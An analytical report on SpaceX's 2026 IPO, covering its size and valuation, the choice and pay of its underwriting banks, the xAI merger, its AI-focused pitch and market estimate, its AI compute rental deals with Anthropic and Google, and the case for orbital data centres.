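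| Reuters, December 9, via RTÉ | Over $25 billion | Over $1 trillion | June or July | Date right; amount and valuation far too low |
| Financial Times, January 28, via China Daily | Up to $50 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Mid-June | Date right; amount and valuation low |
| Reuters, April | Over $50 billion | – | – | Amount low |
| Press reports by May 20, via Michigan Public | About $80 billion | Over $1 trillion | Mid-June | Date right; amount slightly high |
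| Outcome | $75.0 billion, or $86.25 billion with the extra shares | About $1.77 trillion | June 12, 2026 | |

Reuters and the Financial Times were the most accurate on timing. Every report before May gave a figure below the IPO's actual size, but most gave it only as a minimum, so the larger IPO did not prove them wrong. The Financial Times gave a maximum, and SpaceX exceeded it by 50%. Any of these reports may still have described SpaceX's plans accurately at the time.

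The IPO grew mainly because SpaceX sold a larger share of itself. Raising $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation would have required selling 2% of the company, but SpaceX sold more than 4%. The higher valuation added much less. In December, Bloomberg's reporters calculated that selling 5% at the $800 billion valuation would raise $40 billion. At the $1.5 trillion target, the same sale would raise $75 billion.

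The valuation rose largely because the company now included xAI. At $135 each, the roughly 2.2 billion shares that SpaceX issued for xAI were worth nearly $300 billion. That is more than the difference between the December target of $1.5 trillion and the new valuation of $1.77 trillion, so SpaceX did not beat its target without xAI. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Seeks $75 Billion in Record IPO to Fund AI, Launch (2)* (2026) based the $1.77 trillion on all outstanding shares, including Musk's 1.3 billion restricted shares, worth $176 billion at that price. He may never meet the conditions for keeping them.

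xAI's spending is also the likeliest reason for selling a larger share, though it may not explain the first increase. The Financial Times reported the $50 billion figure five days before the merger took effect. Johnsen may already have been planning for the merged company's needs, or his calls with investors may have persuaded him that he could sell more. Either way, the December figure would not have lasted long after the merger. At the first-quarter rate of capital spending, $30 billion would have paid for about nine months, and the $85.7 billion that SpaceX received would pay for about two years.

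## Choosing the banks to lead the offering

SpaceX began hearing pitches from banks within days of Johnsen's letter to shareholders. The Asia Business Daily's *SpaceX to Begin IPO Advisory Firm Selection Process This Week* cites a December 14 Wall Street Journal report that the presentations would take place that week. By December 19, the press considered Morgan Stanley the favorite. The bank had worked with Musk for at least 15 years. Five months later, SpaceX published a prospectus that listed Goldman Sachs first on the cover and Morgan Stanley second.

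### What a lead bank does

In an IPO, the underwriters buy shares from the company at a small discount, which is their fee, and resell them to investors at the offering price. SpaceX's underwriters had to buy all 555.6 million shares if they bought any, but banks normally sign such an agreement only after collecting investors' orders, so they carry the risk of being left with unsold shares for a short time.

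The lead-left bank coordinates this work. That position gave Goldman control over the roadshow, the discussions of price and valuation, and important decisions about who received shares, according to sources cited in the Financial Times' *Goldman Sachs eclipses Morgan Stanley’s Michael Grimes on SpaceX IPO*.

SpaceX's prospectus shows a more even division of roles among the banks. Five banks represented the whole group and negotiated the price with SpaceX. Only Goldman can let existing shareholders, including Musk, sell before their lock-up ends. Morgan Stanley ran the program that reserved up to 5% of the shares for employees and people chosen by SpaceX's executives. It was also the stabilization agent, the bank that supports the share price in the first weeks of trading.

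To stabilize the price, the banks first sell up to 83.3 million more shares than the base offering contains. If the price drops below $135, the agent buys back the extra shares in the market, which supports the price and earns the banks the difference. If the price stays above $135, the banks use their option to buy that many shares from SpaceX at $135.

If the banks had bought the 83.3 million extra shares on the market at $130, they would have earned more than $400 million, nearly as much as their entire fee. That may be why a person close to SpaceX told the Financial Times that stabilization was likely to be the most lucrative role. But the banks bought all the extra shares from SpaceX at the IPO price, without a fee, so they made no profit on them.

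### What a company weighs

In a bake-off, a bank typically presents its estimate of the company's value, the investors it expects to buy shares, and its marketing plan. The valuation is the least dependable part because the bank isn't bound by it. The bank can name a high figure to win the job and lower it months later, when changing banks would be awkward for the company. SpaceX had some protection because Johnsen was holding his own calls with investors and could compare their answers with the banks' promises.

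The banks' reach among investors matters a great deal in such a large offering. SpaceX's banks were to cover institutions, wealthy individuals and small investors in different regions, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lines up 21 banks for mega IPO, code-named project Apex*. Three of them (ING, BTG Pactual and Mirae) are not registered as brokers in the US and cannot freely sell the shares there, so SpaceX presumably wanted them for their customers outside the US.

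Morgan Stanley could also offer E*Trade, its online brokerage. In March, Reuters reported that E*Trade might lead the sale to small investors and that SpaceX was considering excluding E*Trade's rivals Robinhood and SoFi, according to Bloomberg's *E*Trade in Talks to Lead SpaceX IPO for Retail, Reuters Says* (2026). But SpaceX's June prospectus included both, along with Schwab and Fidelity.

A company also wants well-regarded research analysts to cover its shares after the listing. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, bars analysts from joining a pitch and bars banks from promising favorable research. But a company can still judge analysts by what they have written about similar businesses.

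Lending to SpaceX appears to have mattered a lot in the choice of banks. In its closing announcement, SpaceX named ten banks as book-running managers, the senior group of underwriters. Affiliates of all ten lent money under SpaceX's $20 billion bridge loan or administered it. The 12 junior banks in the announcement are not among the lenders SpaceX disclosed. The match is too exact to be a coincidence, though SpaceX may have rewarded its lenders or may have expected its chosen banks to lend.

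The bridge loan also gave the banks a conflict of interest. SpaceX had said it might use some of the IPO money to refinance the loan, so the banks were selling shares whose proceeds might be used to repay them.

### Why banks fight for lead left

Most of the reward for leading an IPO may come from sources other than the fee. *A $7 billion horse race* (Tully, 2026) cites Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, who explains that the lead-left bank decides how many shares each fund receives. Funds want as many as they can get because IPO shares rise by an average of 19% on their first day. To improve their chances, they pay the bank "soft dollars", which are trading commissions well above the bank's cost of carrying out the trades.

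Before SpaceX listed, Ritter calculated that if the shares rose 20% on the first day, investors in an $86 billion offering would gain about $17 billion. He estimated that at least 30% of this would flow back to the banks, or around $5 billion, which is ten times the $500 million fee. The lead bank would receive the largest part.

Ritter's estimate is probably too high for SpaceX. Mealha reports in *Goldman Sachs reportedly selected to lead SpaceX IPO* that the company was considering reserving up to 30% of the shares for small investors. Small investors don't send banks soft dollars on the scale that funds do. FINRA also forbids banks to demand excessive commissions in return for IPO shares, so any such exchange must be informal. Still, even a fifth of Ritter's estimate would be twice the fee.

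Soft dollars also give the lead bank a reason to set the price too low, because a bigger first-day jump makes its allocations more valuable to funds. Bill Gurley warned about this underpricing, and choosing a different bank would not remove the incentive for it. SpaceX could limit the underpricing by pressing for a higher price or by deciding for itself who received the shares.

Banks can also make money while competing to lead an offering. Goldman and Morgan Stanley were competing for the OpenAI and Anthropic offerings as well, and Ritter believed funds were sending soft dollars to both banks in advance because the funds did not know which bank would win.

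### From front-runner to second place

Reuters' *Morgan Stanley seen as front-runner for SpaceX IPO* (2025) cites three people for its claim that Morgan Stanley was ahead of other banks. The selection process was still under way, with Goldman and JPMorgan also competing, and the sources warned that Morgan Stanley was not certain to win. Two of them said Musk could choose the lead banks before the end of the year.

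Their case rested mainly on Morgan Stanley's history with Musk. The bank had advised him on his 2022 purchase of Twitter and led the financing. One of its bankers on that deal, Anthony Armstrong, had become xAI's chief financial officer, and another former Morgan Stanley banker, Jared Birchall, ran Musk's family office. Goldman also had a claim, since it had been lead left on Tesla's 2010 IPO, in which Morgan Stanley had a lesser role.

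On January 22 the Financial Times was first to report that SpaceX was lining up Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley. Other reports that day differed on how settled this was. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Is Said to Line Up Banks to Lead Mega-IPO* (2026) said that SpaceX "has lined up" the four, but added that it had made no final decisions and that more banks were in talks. Reuters' *SpaceX lines up four Wall Street banks for mega 2026 IPO* cited a single source, who said only that SpaceX was considering them for senior roles. None of these reports established which bank would be lead left.

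By about April 1, Citigroup had joined the leading group, and 16 other banks had signed on in smaller roles, Reuters reported. The total of 21 was large for a big listing, though the chip designer Arm had used close to 30 in 2023.

SpaceX's drafts narrow down when it settled the order of the banks. Its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1* (2026), dated March 30, has no banks on its cover. *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2* (2026), dated May 7, lists Goldman first and Morgan Stanley second, followed by Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan. The Wall Street Journal and then Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Is Said to Lead SpaceX’s Mega-IPO Bank Lineup* (2026) reported Goldman's win on May 19. The public prospectus named 23 banks, two more than Reuters had counted the day before.

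### Why Goldman came first

The fullest explanation comes from unnamed people who told the Financial Times that Goldman had prepared for the IPO for years and drafted the prospectus in December. Morgan Stanley was then without Michael Grimes, the banker closest to Musk, who had left in 2025 for a job at the US Department of Commerce. Grimes returned in February 2026, but other Morgan Stanley bankers did the daily work on the IPO. One person said the bank "showed up late" and relied too heavily on Grimes's relationship with Musk.

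This account would explain why the December reports were wrong. Reuters' sources based their prediction on Morgan Stanley's ties to Musk, but the person at the center of those ties was working in Washington at the time. Many of Goldman's rivals thought it would not get the job because it had advised Twitter's board against Musk in 2022.

The Financial Times' sources said Goldman had drafted the prospectus before news of the IPO emerged in January, but that news had come out in early December. Whoever supplied that detail either had the dates wrong or was thinking of a later announcement.

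Goldman probably ranked above Morgan Stanley, since SpaceX gave Goldman alone the power to release shareholders from their lock-ups. Some people told the paper that Morgan Stanley came second only because SpaceX had listed its two main advisers alphabetically. The next three banks are also in alphabetical order, which fits this explanation. Even in second place, Morgan Stanley did well out of the deal. It had advised SpaceX on buying xAI, and it had the stabilization role.

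Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, had also lobbied Musk personally, working with his staff on direct messages sent through X, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman CEO Slides Into Musk’s DMs During Bid to Lead SpaceX IPO* (2026). Solomon later played down the messages' importance. According to Jain's *David Solomon Says Goldman Didn't Win The SpaceX IPO In 6 Months* (2026), he said that Musk had largely stopped answering texts and emails, and that Goldman had won the job "over the last 20 years", though SpaceX had decided only in the last six months. Solomon had an obvious interest in crediting loyalty over lobbying, but the timing he gave fits a choice made between the December bake-off and the May draft.

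Goldman also had stronger recent results from share offerings. Morgan Stanley earned the most from them in 2025, at nearly $2 billion, but Goldman overtook it in the fourth quarter and earned $535 million to Morgan Stanley's $396 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *SpaceX IPO Sets Stage for Clash of Wall Street Titans*. No source has said that these figures influenced SpaceX.

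### A small percentage of a very large sum

The underwriters' discount was $0.90 a share, or $500 million in total, according to the final prospectus as reported in orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). That is two-thirds of 1% of the $75 billion base offering.

| IPO | Amount raised | Fee | Fee rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mid-sized US IPO | – | – | About 7% |
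| Medline, 2025 | $7.2 billion | $156.5 million | 2.2% |
| Facebook, 2012 | $16 billion | About $176 million | 1.1% |
| SpaceX, base offering | $75.0 billion | $500 million | 0.67% |
| SpaceX, with the extra shares | $86.25 billion | $500 million | 0.58% |

Banks usually charge a lower percentage on larger offerings, because selling ten times as many shares does not take ten times the work. If SpaceX had paid the same rate as Medline, a medical supplies company, it would have owed $1.6 billion. The Daily Upside reported that some early estimates had put SpaceX's fee at $1 billion.

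The May 7 draft would have given the banks their usual discount on the extra shares. By June 3 SpaceX had removed the discount, which saved it $75 million at the final rate. Banks that expected to earn more from trading and future business than from the fee had little reason to withdraw over this.

Goldman, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America received about 85% of the shares to sell, according to Tully (2026) in *SpaceX stock falls back to earth*. If the fee was split in proportion to the shares, these five would have earned about $425 million before expenses, an average of $85 million each. The other 18 banks would have shared $75 million, about $4 million each. The American Bazaar reported in June that some junior banks were frustrated by their small fees and limited roles.

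### The Grok subscriptions

On April 3 the New York Times reported that Musk had required all the banks, lawyers and auditors working on the IPO to subscribe to Grok, his AI chatbot. According to TechSpot, the report relied on four people, three of whom said that some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars on Grok and had begun building it into their computer systems. MediaPost's *Musk Said To Demand SpaceX IPO Investors Buy Grok Subs* describes a similar demand that the banks advertise on X.

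Reuters' *Musk asks SpaceX IPO banks to buy Grok AI subscriptions, NYT reports* (2026) gave the spending as an annual figure. Musk and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters' questions, and the five lead banks it contacted did not immediately respond either. SpaceX later acknowledged in its prospectus that some underwriters were its "customers in arm's length transactions", but it did not name them or say what they bought. An arm's length deal is one that unrelated parties would freely agree to, so a purchase that a bank had to make to keep its place in the IPO would not easily qualify.

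A required Grok subscription works much like a discount on the bank's fee. A lead bank that earned $85 million from the IPO and paid $30 million a year for Grok would have handed back its fee within three years. But a lower fee would only have increased SpaceX's IPO proceeds, whereas Grok subscriptions count as revenue in the AI segment. If five banks each paid $30 million a year, the $150 million total would equal nearly 5% of that segment's 2025 revenue.

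Grok sales to SpaceX's own bankers matter because SpaceX was asking investors to pay for its AI business, and those sales could look like ordinary demand. Underwriters are also supposed to check a company's prospectus before selling its shares, and these banks might have been checking sales that came from their own purchases. Large banks do buy a lot of AI software, and some may have found Grok useful, but a bank's willingness to buy it doesn't indicate how well the bank will sell shares.

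### Ratings from the banks that sold the shares

After an IPO, the underwriters' analysts must wait through a quiet period before publishing research. Other brokers do not have to wait, according to The Star's *Oppenheimer launches Wall Street's first coverage of SpaceX with bullish outlook* (2026). The quiet period for SpaceX's banks lasted 25 days, and they published most of their reports on July 7, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026).

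Seventeen of the 23 underwriters published price targets, which are forecasts of the share price in 12 to 18 months. William Blair recommended the shares without a target, and five banks gave neither. (Tully's article also mentions 18 banks with targets, apparently counting William Blair.) Tully put the median target at $225, 41% above the July 6 closing price of $160. The lowest was $190, from Stifel, and the highest was $800, from Raymond James, although that forecast seems to extend as far as 2031. None of the underwriters gave a neutral or negative rating.

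The Daily Upside listed four targets for the lead banks: Goldman's $205, JPMorgan's $225, Bank of America's $235 and Morgan Stanley's $300. If analysts were simply rewarding SpaceX for their bank's role, Goldman's target might have been the highest rather than the lowest. XTB gives Deutsche Bank's target as $255 and Tully gives it as $225, but the median is the same either way.

The targets sit awkwardly with the price the same banks had helped set less than four weeks earlier. A share worth $225 in 15 months would be worth about $190 today to an investor who wants a 15% annual return, and the banks had just sold it for $135. Either they had priced the IPO far too low for SpaceX, or their analysts were now too optimistic for the investors reading them. (Their forecasts of SpaceX's revenue are a separate matter.)

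Ritter thought the analysts had largely copied one another. He told Tully that they seemed to take the current price, add a large increase similar to everyone else's, and avoid standing out. Fourteen of the 17 targets were between $200 and $250. Tully's article includes no reply from the banks, though they could fairly answer that analysts with the same prospectus and company guidance often reach similar figures.

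Analysts at firms without an underwriting role disagreed about SpaceX much more than the underwriters' analysts did. Oppenheimer was positive before trading began, and New Street Research set a target of $165, but MoffettNathanson was neutral, and Morningstar valued the company at $780 billion, less than half of what SpaceX was seeking. This wider range is better evidence of a conflict of interest than the underwriters' optimism alone, because any of their analysts who doubted SpaceX could also have published a neutral rating, and none did.

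US regulators had tackled this conflict before. In 2003 and 2004, twelve investment banks, including Goldman, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Citigroup, reached settlements worth $1.5 billion over analysts who had issued positive research to help win banking business (Stempel, 2025, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*). The settlements' restrictions included a barrier to communication between analysts and investment bankers (Ropes & Gray, 2025).

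The SEC agreed to end those restrictions on December 5, 2025, by coincidence the day the first reports of SpaceX's IPO appeared. A federal court has since approved the change, according to FINRA. The banks had argued that FINRA's Rule 2241, in force since 2015, already covered the problem. Their lawyer Abby Rudzin also said in O'Melveny's *SEC Eases Decades-Old Wall Street Analyst Restrictions* (2025) that two sets of rules were unnecessary. The change probably does not explain the SpaceX ratings, since underwriters' analysts usually favored new listings under the old restrictions too.

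## Building the pitch to investors around AI

The banks that pitched to SpaceX in December were competing to sell shares in a rocket and satellite company. By the time they offered the shares to investors in June, SpaceX was marketing itself largely as an AI company. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) noted that AI made up 93% of the market SpaceX said it could serve. AI brought in only 17% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, all from businesses the company did not buy until February.

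### From one project to a million satellites

AI was a small part of Johnsen's December 12 letter. He wrote that SpaceX would use the IPO money to "ramp Starship to an insane flight rate", put AI data centers in space and build a moon base. Behind the Black's *SpaceX official confirms it is considering an IPO* also quotes him listing missions to Mars. The data centers fit the plan for constant Starship flights, because computing satellites would give the rocket an enormous amount of cargo. SpaceX did not yet own an AI model, so its AI plan was limited to hardware in orbit.

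On January 30, seven weeks after the letter, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, for permission to operate up to one million computing satellites, about a hundred times the number it had in orbit. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the satellites would fly at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers, some of them in sun-synchronous orbits, where a satellite can stay in almost constant sunlight. Lasers would connect them to one another and to Starlink, which would relay their data to the ground. SpaceX said it wanted to build the network to "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (Fortune, 2026).

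The size of the application is weak evidence of a firm plan, because SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines for launching satellites and the bond that operators post as security. The deadlines exist to stop companies from holding frequencies that others could use. Without the deadlines or the bond, SpaceX would have risked very little by asking for a million satellites and launching a few thousand, or none.

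The FCC approved the system, Starmind, on November 25, 2026, more than five months after the IPO, but its approval is not evidence that computing in orbit can be profitable. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX launched no faster than the FCC requires, it would have to launch half a million satellites in the last two years. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision, but the FCC held that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

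### The merger with xAI

SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI on Monday, February 2, one business day after it filed the application. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). xAI made up a fifth of the combined $1.25 trillion.

At the $527 merger price, SpaceX's valuation had risen by $200 billion in seven weeks, though Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. The merger valued xAI at 78 times the AI business's 2025 revenue, compared with 65 times for SpaceX, even though SpaceX was making an operating profit and the AI business was losing two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

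SpaceX's merger with xAI also gave it the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025 for $33 billion in stock, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune counts that purchase among several deals in which Musk has mixed his companies' finances. Tesla had revealed a $2 billion investment in xAI days before the merger.

Musk said the reason for the merger was energy. Philyaw and Curriden (2026), in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*, quote him as saying that data centers on Earth could not get enough of it without "imposing hardship on communities and the environment". SpaceX's rockets would carry the data centers into orbit instead. The Decoder, an AI news site, said economics probably mattered just as much.

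The figures support The Decoder's view. The AI business had heavy capital spending and was losing money even before depreciation, so it needed a steady supply of cash from elsewhere. After the merger it could draw on Starlink's profits and, from June, on the IPO proceeds. Musk's energy argument explains why AI companies might want SpaceX to launch computing satellites for them. It explains less well why SpaceX had to own one of those companies, since it could have offered launches or orbital computing to all of them. The best reason for owning one is that xAI gave SpaceX a guaranteed first customer.

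Bankers suggested that the merger could complicate the listing, according to the Turkish news site Harici, but SpaceX's executives kept to their June target.

### The argument in the S-1

By April the pitch had shifted again, from hardware in orbit to business software. After reviewing SpaceX's S-1, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) that the company now saw a bigger opportunity in building AI for businesses than in space. The filing, which SpaceX published in May, combines orbital hardware and AI for businesses in one argument.

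SpaceX's pitch starts with the cost of computing. AI models work better when they have more processing capacity, both in training and when they answer questions. They process text and images in small units called tokens. A company that can process tokens more cheaply can train better models, which attract more users. SpaceX says the cost of a token depends on the model, the chips and the energy. It expects to beat its rivals on chips and energy.

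The pitch links SpaceX's rockets to AI through the demand for energy. US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025, while data centers' needs grew much faster. SpaceX says that solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy for their area as panels on the ground, and that a satellite needs no building or grid connection. It already has the rockets, the satellite factories and the Starlink network to carry results to customers. It expects to launch its first computing satellites as early as 2028, and aims eventually to add 100 gigawatts of capacity a year. That would require launching about one million metric tons annually, compared with the total of about 7,400 that SpaceX had launched by March 2026.

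SpaceX plans to make cheaper chips with Tesla and Intel through a manufacturing project named Terafab, but by June it had agreed only on a general framework with Tesla, not on any specific project. For data centers on the ground, its main evidence is how quickly xAI has built them. xAI brought the first part of Colossus, its data center in Memphis, into service in 122 days, and the first part of Colossus II in 91. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years, but that benchmark is for a 100-megawatt center on an undeveloped site. xAI put Colossus in an existing factory, so the comparison favors it, though it still built very quickly.

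SpaceX offers Grok to consumers, businesses and governments, and says that access to X's live posts makes the model better informed. SpaceX and Tesla are also developing Macrohard, a system of software agents that would do the computer work of entire companies. PYMNTS's *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI* describes the pitch as a bet that owning infrastructure, more than writing software, will decide who wins in AI.

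The case is strongest in launch and satellites, where SpaceX has a long record, and weakest in software. SpaceX reported 550 million monthly users of Grok and X combined in March 2026, but only 117 million of them had used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million in December. In the same filing, SpaceX described its AI business as "in a relatively early stage", with a strategy that was "still developing".

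SpaceX also gave two different accounts of how ready the orbital technology was. It told investors that its 100-gigawatt goal did not require "fundamental technological advances". Elsewhere it listed orbital computing among projects that involve great technical complexity and "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist". Lawyers write risk disclosures broadly to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But an investor who read only the confident passages would have underestimated the technical risk.

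### How SpaceX reached $28.5 trillion

SpaceX estimated its total addressable market, the revenue it would earn if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion and called it the largest in human history. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) pointed out that this is slightly less than U.S. GDP.

| Market | SpaceX's estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Space services | $370 billion | 1% |
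| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 3% |
| Starlink Mobile | $740 billion | 3% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| AI consumer subscriptions | $760 billion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% |
| AI enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | 80% |

The space and connectivity figures are fairly easy to retrace. For space, SpaceX took a research firm's estimate of the 2025 market and left out satellite communications, which it counts under Starlink. For broadband, it multiplied 1.8 billion households by an average of $31 a month to get $660 billion a year, then added about $205 billion for businesses and governments. For mobile service, it multiplied eight billion connected devices by about $8 a month.

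The prices in these calculations are reasonable, since SpaceX assumed much lower ones in poorer countries. But the number of customers is not a forecast, because SpaceX will never sign up all of those 1.8 billion households. Starlink's 10.3 million subscribers are about 0.6% of them.

The AI estimate is less solid. SpaceX based most of the space and connectivity figures on what customers spend now, but it calls the $26.5 trillion AI market "projected", so the total mixes present and future spending. Enterprise applications account for $22.7 trillion of the AI market. Companies spend far less than that on software today, so the figure makes sense only if AI takes over much of the work they now pay people to do.

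Even if that happens, the revenue may not follow. If AI can do a job for a tenth of the salary, competing suppliers would cut their prices to win business, and customers would keep much of the saving. The market for AI would then be far smaller than the wages it replaced.

The total probably also counts some money twice, because SpaceX adds the markets for infrastructure and applications together. A company that sells an AI application pays for its computing out of what its customers pay, so the same money appears in both markets. A supplier that owned both the application and the chips would collect that money only once.

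SpaceX's market estimate excludes China and Russia, as well as markets the company hopes to create, such as space tourism, asteroid mining and a lunar economy, so it could have been even larger. The omissions that matter to investors are competitors, costs and dates. The estimate measures revenue, not profit, and doesn't indicate how much of that revenue SpaceX could win or how soon.

The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, calculated that the total market SpaceX claimed was about 1,500 times its annual revenue. It concluded that competing seriously for this market would take several times as much capital as the IPO and SpaceX's disclosed commitments combined. SpaceX's 2025 revenue was 0.8% of the market it claimed in space and connectivity, but 0.01% of the market it claimed in AI. SpaceX warned investors that its estimates might prove inaccurate (New Space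 Economy, 2026).

### What the AI segment earned and spent

The AI business looks much weaker in the accounts than in the market estimate. The table combines the space and connectivity segments.

| In $ millions | Space and connectivity, 2025 | AI, 2025 | Space and connectivity, first quarter of 2026 | AI, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 15,473 | 3,201 | 3,876 | 818 |
| Operating profit or loss | 3,766 | −6,355 | 526 | −2,469 |
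| Capital spending | 8,010 | 12,727 | 2,384 | 7,723 |

AI accounted for 61% of the merged company's $20.7 billion of capital spending in 2025, and 76% of its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. The AI business's operating loss exceeded the older businesses' profit in both periods, so the merged company lost $2.6 billion in 2025 and $1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* observed that SpaceX makes most of its revenue from telecommunications and spends most of its money on AI.

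Investors often accept losses like these from a fast-growing business, but the AI segment was not growing fast. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue was only 2% above its quarterly average for 2025, while its operating loss was 55% larger and its capital spending was 2.4 times as high. The segment includes X, and advertising is usually weak early in the year, so a slow quarter at X may have hidden some growth at Grok. Including X also means that the segment's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion overstates what customers were paying for AI.

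In SpaceX's defense, about $5.1 billion of the segment's 2025 operating loss came from depreciation, share-based pay and similar items. Without them, the segment lost $1.2 billion. Depreciation is still a real cost, because AI chips lose value quickly and SpaceX will have to replace them. But a data center that opened in early 2026 could not have earned much by March. In May and June, SpaceX found two large customers, both competitors, for its new capacity.

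### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

On May 3 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus and Colossus II. Google signed a similar contract on June 5, the day after the roadshow opened. Google will pay $920 million a month from October, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). At full rates the two contracts would bring in $26 billion a year, which is eight times the AI segment's 2025 revenue and well above the merged company's total revenue that year.

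| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Monthly fee per chip | About $3,850 | About $8,360 |
| End of full term | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total over the full term | About $45 billion | About $30 billion |
| Earliest exit by giving notice | About November 2026 | About the end of March 2027 |

Either side can end these deals long before 2029. According to SpaceX's June filing, either party can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Either party to the Google contract can give 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. According to Verdict, if SpaceX has not supplied all the chips by September 30, it has a one-month grace period, after which Google can cancel or pay less for the chips it has received.

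In late May Musk wrote on X that the Anthropic deal was a 180-day lease, which seemed to contradict the three-year term SpaceX had disclosed. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated his post as a reversal. The two descriptions are compatible if Musk meant the earliest the deal could end, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days.

Only a small part of the $75 billion total is guaranteed. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026) estimates that the customers were bound to pay at most about $9 billion, assuming Anthropic could give notice as soon as it signed. Allowing for the initial three months raises the maximum to about $13 billion, with $7.5 billion from Anthropic and $5.5 billion from Google. The actual amount is lower because both customers pay reduced fees while SpaceX brings the chips into service.

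The AI segment spent $20.5 billion on capital projects in the 15 months to March 2026. A full year of payments from both contracts would cover that, but the secure payments alone would not, even before SpaceX paid for electricity and staff. SpaceX therefore needed its customers to stay longer than they had to, or to replace them quickly if they left. It also had to spend first, since the Google contract required it to have 110,000 chips ready within four months.

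### Proof of demand, or a retreat from building models

SpaceX presented the Anthropic deal as a sign of how valuable large AI data centers had become. This is largely convincing, because Anthropic and Google compete with Grok and have no reason to do SpaceX a favor, so they are unlikely to pay such sums for chips they don't need. Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic, perhaps because its chips are newer or because capacity had become scarcer. Anthropic's contract is the better evidence, though, because Google has a connection to SpaceX through its executive Donald Harrison, who was on SpaceX's board in December.

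SpaceX may instead have rented out the chips because Grok did not need them. Anthropic took all the available capacity at the original Colossus site, which xAI had built, according to iAfrica. If SpaceX expected to overtake Anthropic, it would have had good reason to keep those chips for itself. Musk responded that SpaceX had asked for the short rental term because it might want the capacity back.

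SpaceX was still investing in AI models and software. It told investors that it had kept enough capacity for its own needs and was training its next model, Grok-5, at Colossus II. In April it had also taken an option to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion in shares, and would owe $10 billion in fees if it backed out.

Still, SpaceX's largest new source of AI revenue was renting out hardware. By its own estimate, infrastructure makes up only 9% of the AI market it described to investors, while enterprise applications make up 86%. The rental contracts are good evidence of demand for ground-based data centers, but they don't show that businesses will pay for Grok. They also supply computing power to two companies SpaceX would have to compete with for those customers.

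## Testing the case for data centers in orbit

Anthropic and Google are renting chips on the ground, so their contracts are no evidence that SpaceX can run data centers in space. Outsiders have to judge that part of the pitch from physics and cost estimates.

SpaceX argues that power is scarce on Earth and plentiful in orbit, and that Starship will make satellites cheap to launch. It believes orbital data centers can eventually undercut those on the ground.

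SpaceX also wants its satellites to carry more than 100 kilowatts of computing power per metric ton, which leaves less than 10 kilograms per kilowatt for the solar panels, radiators, chips, structure and propulsion. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*, a trade-press analysis, notes that SpaceX has not disclosed the satellites' power design or how it would build large enough radiators.

### Power

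Data centers on Earth do face a power shortage. Turyshev's *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that US data centers drew an average of about 20 gigawatts in 2023 and could draw 37 to 66 by 2028. The main difficulty is getting grid connections, transmission lines and equipment to the right place in time. Space Insider estimates that a large grid connection takes five to eight years in the US and Europe, a wait that satellites avoid.

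SpaceX's own record makes the problem look less urgent, though. At Colossus II, it brought a second cluster of 220 megawatts into service in 64 days. The company relies heavily on gas turbines and warns that gas and turbines may become harder to get. But in 2026 it could still add power far faster on Earth than in orbit, where 220 megawatts would take 2,200 satellites of 100 kilowatts each.

SpaceX's claim that solar panels yield over five times as much energy in orbit as on the ground holds up. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. A fifth of that is about 270 watts, a plausible average for a sunny place on Earth once night and clouds are included. Google's main study of orbital computing, Project Suncatcher, finds that a panel in orbit can yield up to eight times as much energy as one at middle latitudes on Earth (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025,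 *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*).

But a company on Earth can make up the difference by installing five times as many panels, along with batteries for the night. SpaceX has to show that launching one panel costs less than that.

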